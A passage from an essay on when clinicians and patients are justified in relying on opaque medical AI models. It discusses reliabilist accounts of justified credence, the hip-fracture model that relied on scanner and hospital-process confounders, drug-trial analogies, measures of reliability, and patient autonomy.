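1. A system's actual trustworthiness at a given time depends on the properties its use requires, such as accuracy, safety and fairness. Its designers can set a minimum level.
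2. Copies of the system may perform differently once hospitals install them. Each copy has an objective probability of being above the minimum at a given time.
3. A user who assesses the system forms a credence that it is trustworthy.
4. That credence is vindicated if it equals the objective probability.
5. It is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce credences equal or close to the objective probabilities.

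Suppose 50 similar hospitals install the same sepsis model, and each copy has an 80% chance of meeting the minimum. A committee that is 80% confident its copy will meet the minimum has a vindicated credence, because it matches the actual chance. But the credence isn't justified if the committee took the figure from a brochure that prints 80% for every product, since the match was luck. A committee that reached 77% by a method that usually comes close would be justified, even though its figure is slightly off.

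Ferrario bases justification on the reliability of the assessment rather than of the algorithm, as computational reliabilism does, so a committee's confidence in an excellent model can be unjustified if the committee assessed it unreliably. Ferrario's version also covers more than accuracy, so a posterior for the share of disagreements with clinicians that a model gets right provides only part of the justification.

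Updating a prior on a paired record is one kind of assessment process, and on Ferrario's account, correct arithmetic alone doesn't justify the result. The process also includes how the hospital chose its cases, when it set its prior and whether it stopped collecting cases as soon as the model was ahead. In the earlier example, 14,000 disagreements made the hospital almost certain of something false because the reference standard came from the clinician's own notes.

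Anyone using the procedure should therefore check how often its past conclusions were right. Suppose a network of hospitals has given 20 models about a 90% probability of being good enough, and larger audits later find that 14 of them were. If the 90% figures had been correct, the chance of 14 or fewer would have been about 1%. The network should treat the next 90% estimate as closer to 70% and look for the cause, which might be priors that are too narrow.

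Few hospitals will assess 20 models, but a hospital can instead simulate records where it knows the true answer and count how often its 95% ranges contain that answer. This would reveal a bad formula or too small a sample, but not a fault in the real record that nobody thought to simulate.

Ferrario also proposes a formula for the reliability of an assessment process. It averages a score for each credence, such as 1 minus its distance from the objective probability, and divides the average by 1 + ε, where ε is the error the assessors will tolerate. The division seems to be a mistake, because choosing a smaller ε raises the result without making any credence more accurate. A hospital never observes the objective probability, so it would have to score its credences against later audits.

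### The hip-fracture model

A common objection to relying on a model's record is that it doesn't show why the model succeeds, and so can't show when the model will stop succeeding. The hip-fracture model mentioned earlier is a good test of this objection. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained it on 17,587 X-rays and tested it on 5,970 others. They could also use the same kind of image to identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and often to tell whether the order was marked as a priority (0.79). Both are related to fractures, since hospitals handle patients with a suspected fracture differently. A program that used only such facts about the hospital's process, and not the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

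To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers kept the same 207 X-rays with fractures and changed the X-rays without fractures that they compared them with. Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint gives the counts:

| How they chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC | Fractures flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
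| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model found about three quarters of the fractures in both tests. But it wrongly flagged 23% of the randomly chosen patients and 63% of those who resembled the fracture patients in their own characteristics and in how the hospital had handled them.

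A radiologist usually knows much of this already. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in the ordinary test set but only 1.2 among the fully matched X-rays. Suppose the radiologist puts a patient's risk at 30% because she is old, has fallen and came in as an urgent case. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 would raise her risk to 55%, but this would count the same evidence twice. Multiplying them by 1.2 would raise it to 34%.

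The record could also suddenly stop predicting the model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital uses scanner A for 200 emergency patients, 40 of whom have a fracture, and scanner B for 800 other patients, 8 of whom do. A model that flags every image from scanner A finds 40 of the 48 fractures and correctly clears 83% of the patients without one. If the hospital then swaps the scanners, the model finds only 8 of the fractures and clears 17%, a drop that nobody could have predicted from the earlier record, however many cases it included.

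Clinicians needed a different kind of test here rather than an explanation. The model might mostly detect broken bones, or it might mostly detect how the hospital handles its patients. An AUC of 0.78 on ordinary X-rays is about equally probable under both hypotheses, so even a million such X-rays wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The matched test does help, because the AUC should have stayed near 0.78 if the model mostly detected broken bones, but it was 0.52, more than eight standard errors lower.

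The researchers ran this test without explaining any outputs. They also ran it on another hip-fracture model, built by Gale and colleagues, whose AUC stayed at 0.99. The second test was easier because there were fewer variables to match on, but validation still revealed a large difference between two black-box models.

This method works only if someone already suspects the scanner, and a hospital can match only on what it records. A model might rely on something nobody recorded, such as a marker that one technician places in the corner of the image. A heat map that highlighted the corner could prompt researchers to test the marker's effect. A heat map might not have revealed the effect of the scanners, which can be spread over the whole image. Such explanations seem more useful to people who design tests than to a radiologist deciding whether to trust one flag.

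Even after running every test it can think of, a hospital should allow for the chance that the model relies on an unknown shortcut. If the hospital puts that chance at 10%, more cases from the same scanners won't lower it much, but good results from hospitals with different equipment and routines would.

### What a drug trial establishes

Ratti and Zuchowski argue in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that the comparison with drugs is useful but incomplete. In drug trials, researchers measure a success rate and also gradually work out the dose, the timing, which patients benefit and what else those patients should or shouldn't take. A doctor can then judge whether a new patient's case is close enough to those conditions for the drug to work.

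Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to specify who should use a model, what equipment and data it needs, how they measured its performance and what it is for. An AUC is incomplete without these details, as a cure rate is without a dose. The hip-fracture model's developers would have had to specify the scanners and how the hospital decided which patients to scan on them.

Aspirin works in much the same way at every hospital because human bodies are similar, but a model's predictions may depend on a local scanner or on local habits of ordering tests. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore a bigger risk with a model than with a drug, and a model needs testing in more places.

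Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while most studies of models measure only whether predictions were right. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model could lead to better care if clinicians understood it. Suppose a black box is right in 80 of its 100 disagreements with clinicians. The clinicians can't tell which 80, so they follow it half the time at random and end up right in 50 cases. Now suppose an interpretable model is right in only 70 of 100 disagreements, but clinicians can follow its reasoning. They accept 60 of its 70 correct answers and only 5 of its 30 wrong ones, so they end up right in 85 cases, more than if they had always followed the black box.

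It is not known whether real explanations help this much, and the Seoul study gives reason to doubt it. But London objects to simpler models only when there is no assurance of an offsetting benefit, so both sides should accept a trial that compares patients' outcomes. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial of this general kind. It assigned 80,033 women in breast screening either to two human readers or to one human reader with AI. The first results, from 2023, showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the readers.

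Sometimes a hospital may not have to trade accuracy for interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often be as accurate as black boxes, particularly on structured data such as laboratory values. If two models have equally good records, a hospital should choose the one it can inspect, since faults like the scanner shortcut will be easier to find.

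### Reliable for which purpose

Reliabilists usually call a process reliable if it produces many more true beliefs than false ones. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, shows that this can mean four things. On the ordinary test set, the hip-fracture model's figures were:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many flagged patients had a fracture? (precision, or positive predictive value) | 9% |
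| How many unflagged patients had none? (negative predictive value) | 99% |
| How many fractures did the model flag? (recall, or sensitivity) | 74% |
| How many patients without a fracture did it leave unflagged? (specificity) | 74% |

The model looks very reliable for concluding that an unflagged patient has no fracture, but very unreliable for concluding that a flagged patient has one. Even the 99% for unflagged patients is unimpressive, because 96.5% of these X-rays showed no fracture.

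Which measure of accuracy matters depends on the goal. In Palermos's example, an art collector who wants to be sure that the painting she buys is a real Picasso needs high precision, and one who wants to buy every Picasso also needs high recall. Similarly, a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know how often the model's flags are correct, while a hospital trying to miss no fractures cares more about sensitivity. This is a good objection to calling a model "reliable" without saying for what, but not to the Bayesian procedure, which gives a probability for a specific claim.

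### What users need to know

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the reliability of a belief also depends on the person who forms it. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A new user may take this as certain, but someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

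They also argue that a process must meet a higher standard to count as reliable when more is at stake. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but should check if it would mean disaster. With credences, a treatment threshold already accounts for the stakes, since a clinician can remain 92% confident while requiring a higher probability for a more dangerous action. High stakes are still a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, because an error in the 92% would do more harm.

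Schmidt and Blatt's strongest objection is that responsible users need reasons they could defend to others. On Ferrario's account, a nurse's credence can be justified even if she has no idea whether the process behind it is sound. Ferrario accepts that the account shares this limitation with similar theories. A nurse on a night shift can't audit a sepsis model, so she has to rely on certifiers, which are institutions that test such systems against accepted standards.

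The certifiers need to know the system's main design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. So some transparency is necessary, though the nurse doesn't need it. It is reasonable to expect her to know who audited the model, on which patients and how recently, and where to report a result that looks wrong.

### From a justified belief to a justified action

Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians can be justified in believing a model's result without being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, because the infection can kill. Others, with the same aim, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

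Suppose both groups accept that the risk is 15%, but the first would treat at any risk above 10% and the second only above 25%. A better track record or an explanation of the algorithm might change the 15% estimate, but we couldn't use either to decide which threshold is right. That depends on how bad it would be to treat unnecessarily or to withhold treatment that was needed, and the parents should have a say in that judgment.

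This is one reason to keep people involved in decisions even when a model is very accurate. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Another reason is that relying on something differs from trusting someone. Holm notes that philosophers often reserve genuine trust for those who can have the right motives, which a model can't. Ferrario replies that it is a mistake to apply expectations from human relationships to machines without justifying doing so. A hospital can leave this unsettled and rely on a model as far as its record allows, while the patient trusts the people who chose it and use it. Those people then have to answer for its mistakes. Durán and Jongsma think this is fair even if the people responsible can't explain the model,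 since physicians already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand.

### What a patient is owed

Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch to show what a prediction leaves out. A black-box model ranks the removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate and list the side effects, but can't explain why this operation is likely to work better than a smaller one. Holm therefore thinks that validation is not enough when doctors and patients make decisions together.

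A track record is also weaker evidence for a ranking of treatments than for a diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a tumor was malignant. But if the woman has both breasts removed and lives for ten years, nobody will know whether she would have lived as long after the smaller operation. Past patients who followed the model's advice may have differed from those who didn't, so the hospital would need a randomized trial. Without one, even supporters of the Validation View should not treat the ranking as validated.

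Even a correct ranking of treatments may not match what a patient wants. Suppose removing both breasts gives her a 94% chance of surviving ten years and a smaller operation gives 92%. She might reasonably prefer the smaller operation. Durán and Jongsma think the danger to her autonomy comes from offering her only one option, not from the opacity of the algorithm. They recommend that a system list several suitable treatments, and that it or the physician explain the risks of each.

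The patient doesn't necessarily need an account of what happened inside the model. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how someone reached a judgment from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. A doctor can often justify a recommendation with evidence from trials of the operation and facts about the patient's tumor. If the model's ranking is the only reason for the recommendation, the doctor should say so and tell her how strong the evidence for the ranking is.

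For a diagnosis, the doctor could tell the patient how often the model was right in cases like hers. Using the earlier table of 1,000 patients, a doctor who disagreed with a flag could say that about 32 of every 100 patients in this situation had the disease, and that nobody can explain why the model flagged her. The doctor could then offer another test, such as a biopsy. If it finds cancer, they no longer have to rely on the model's prediction.
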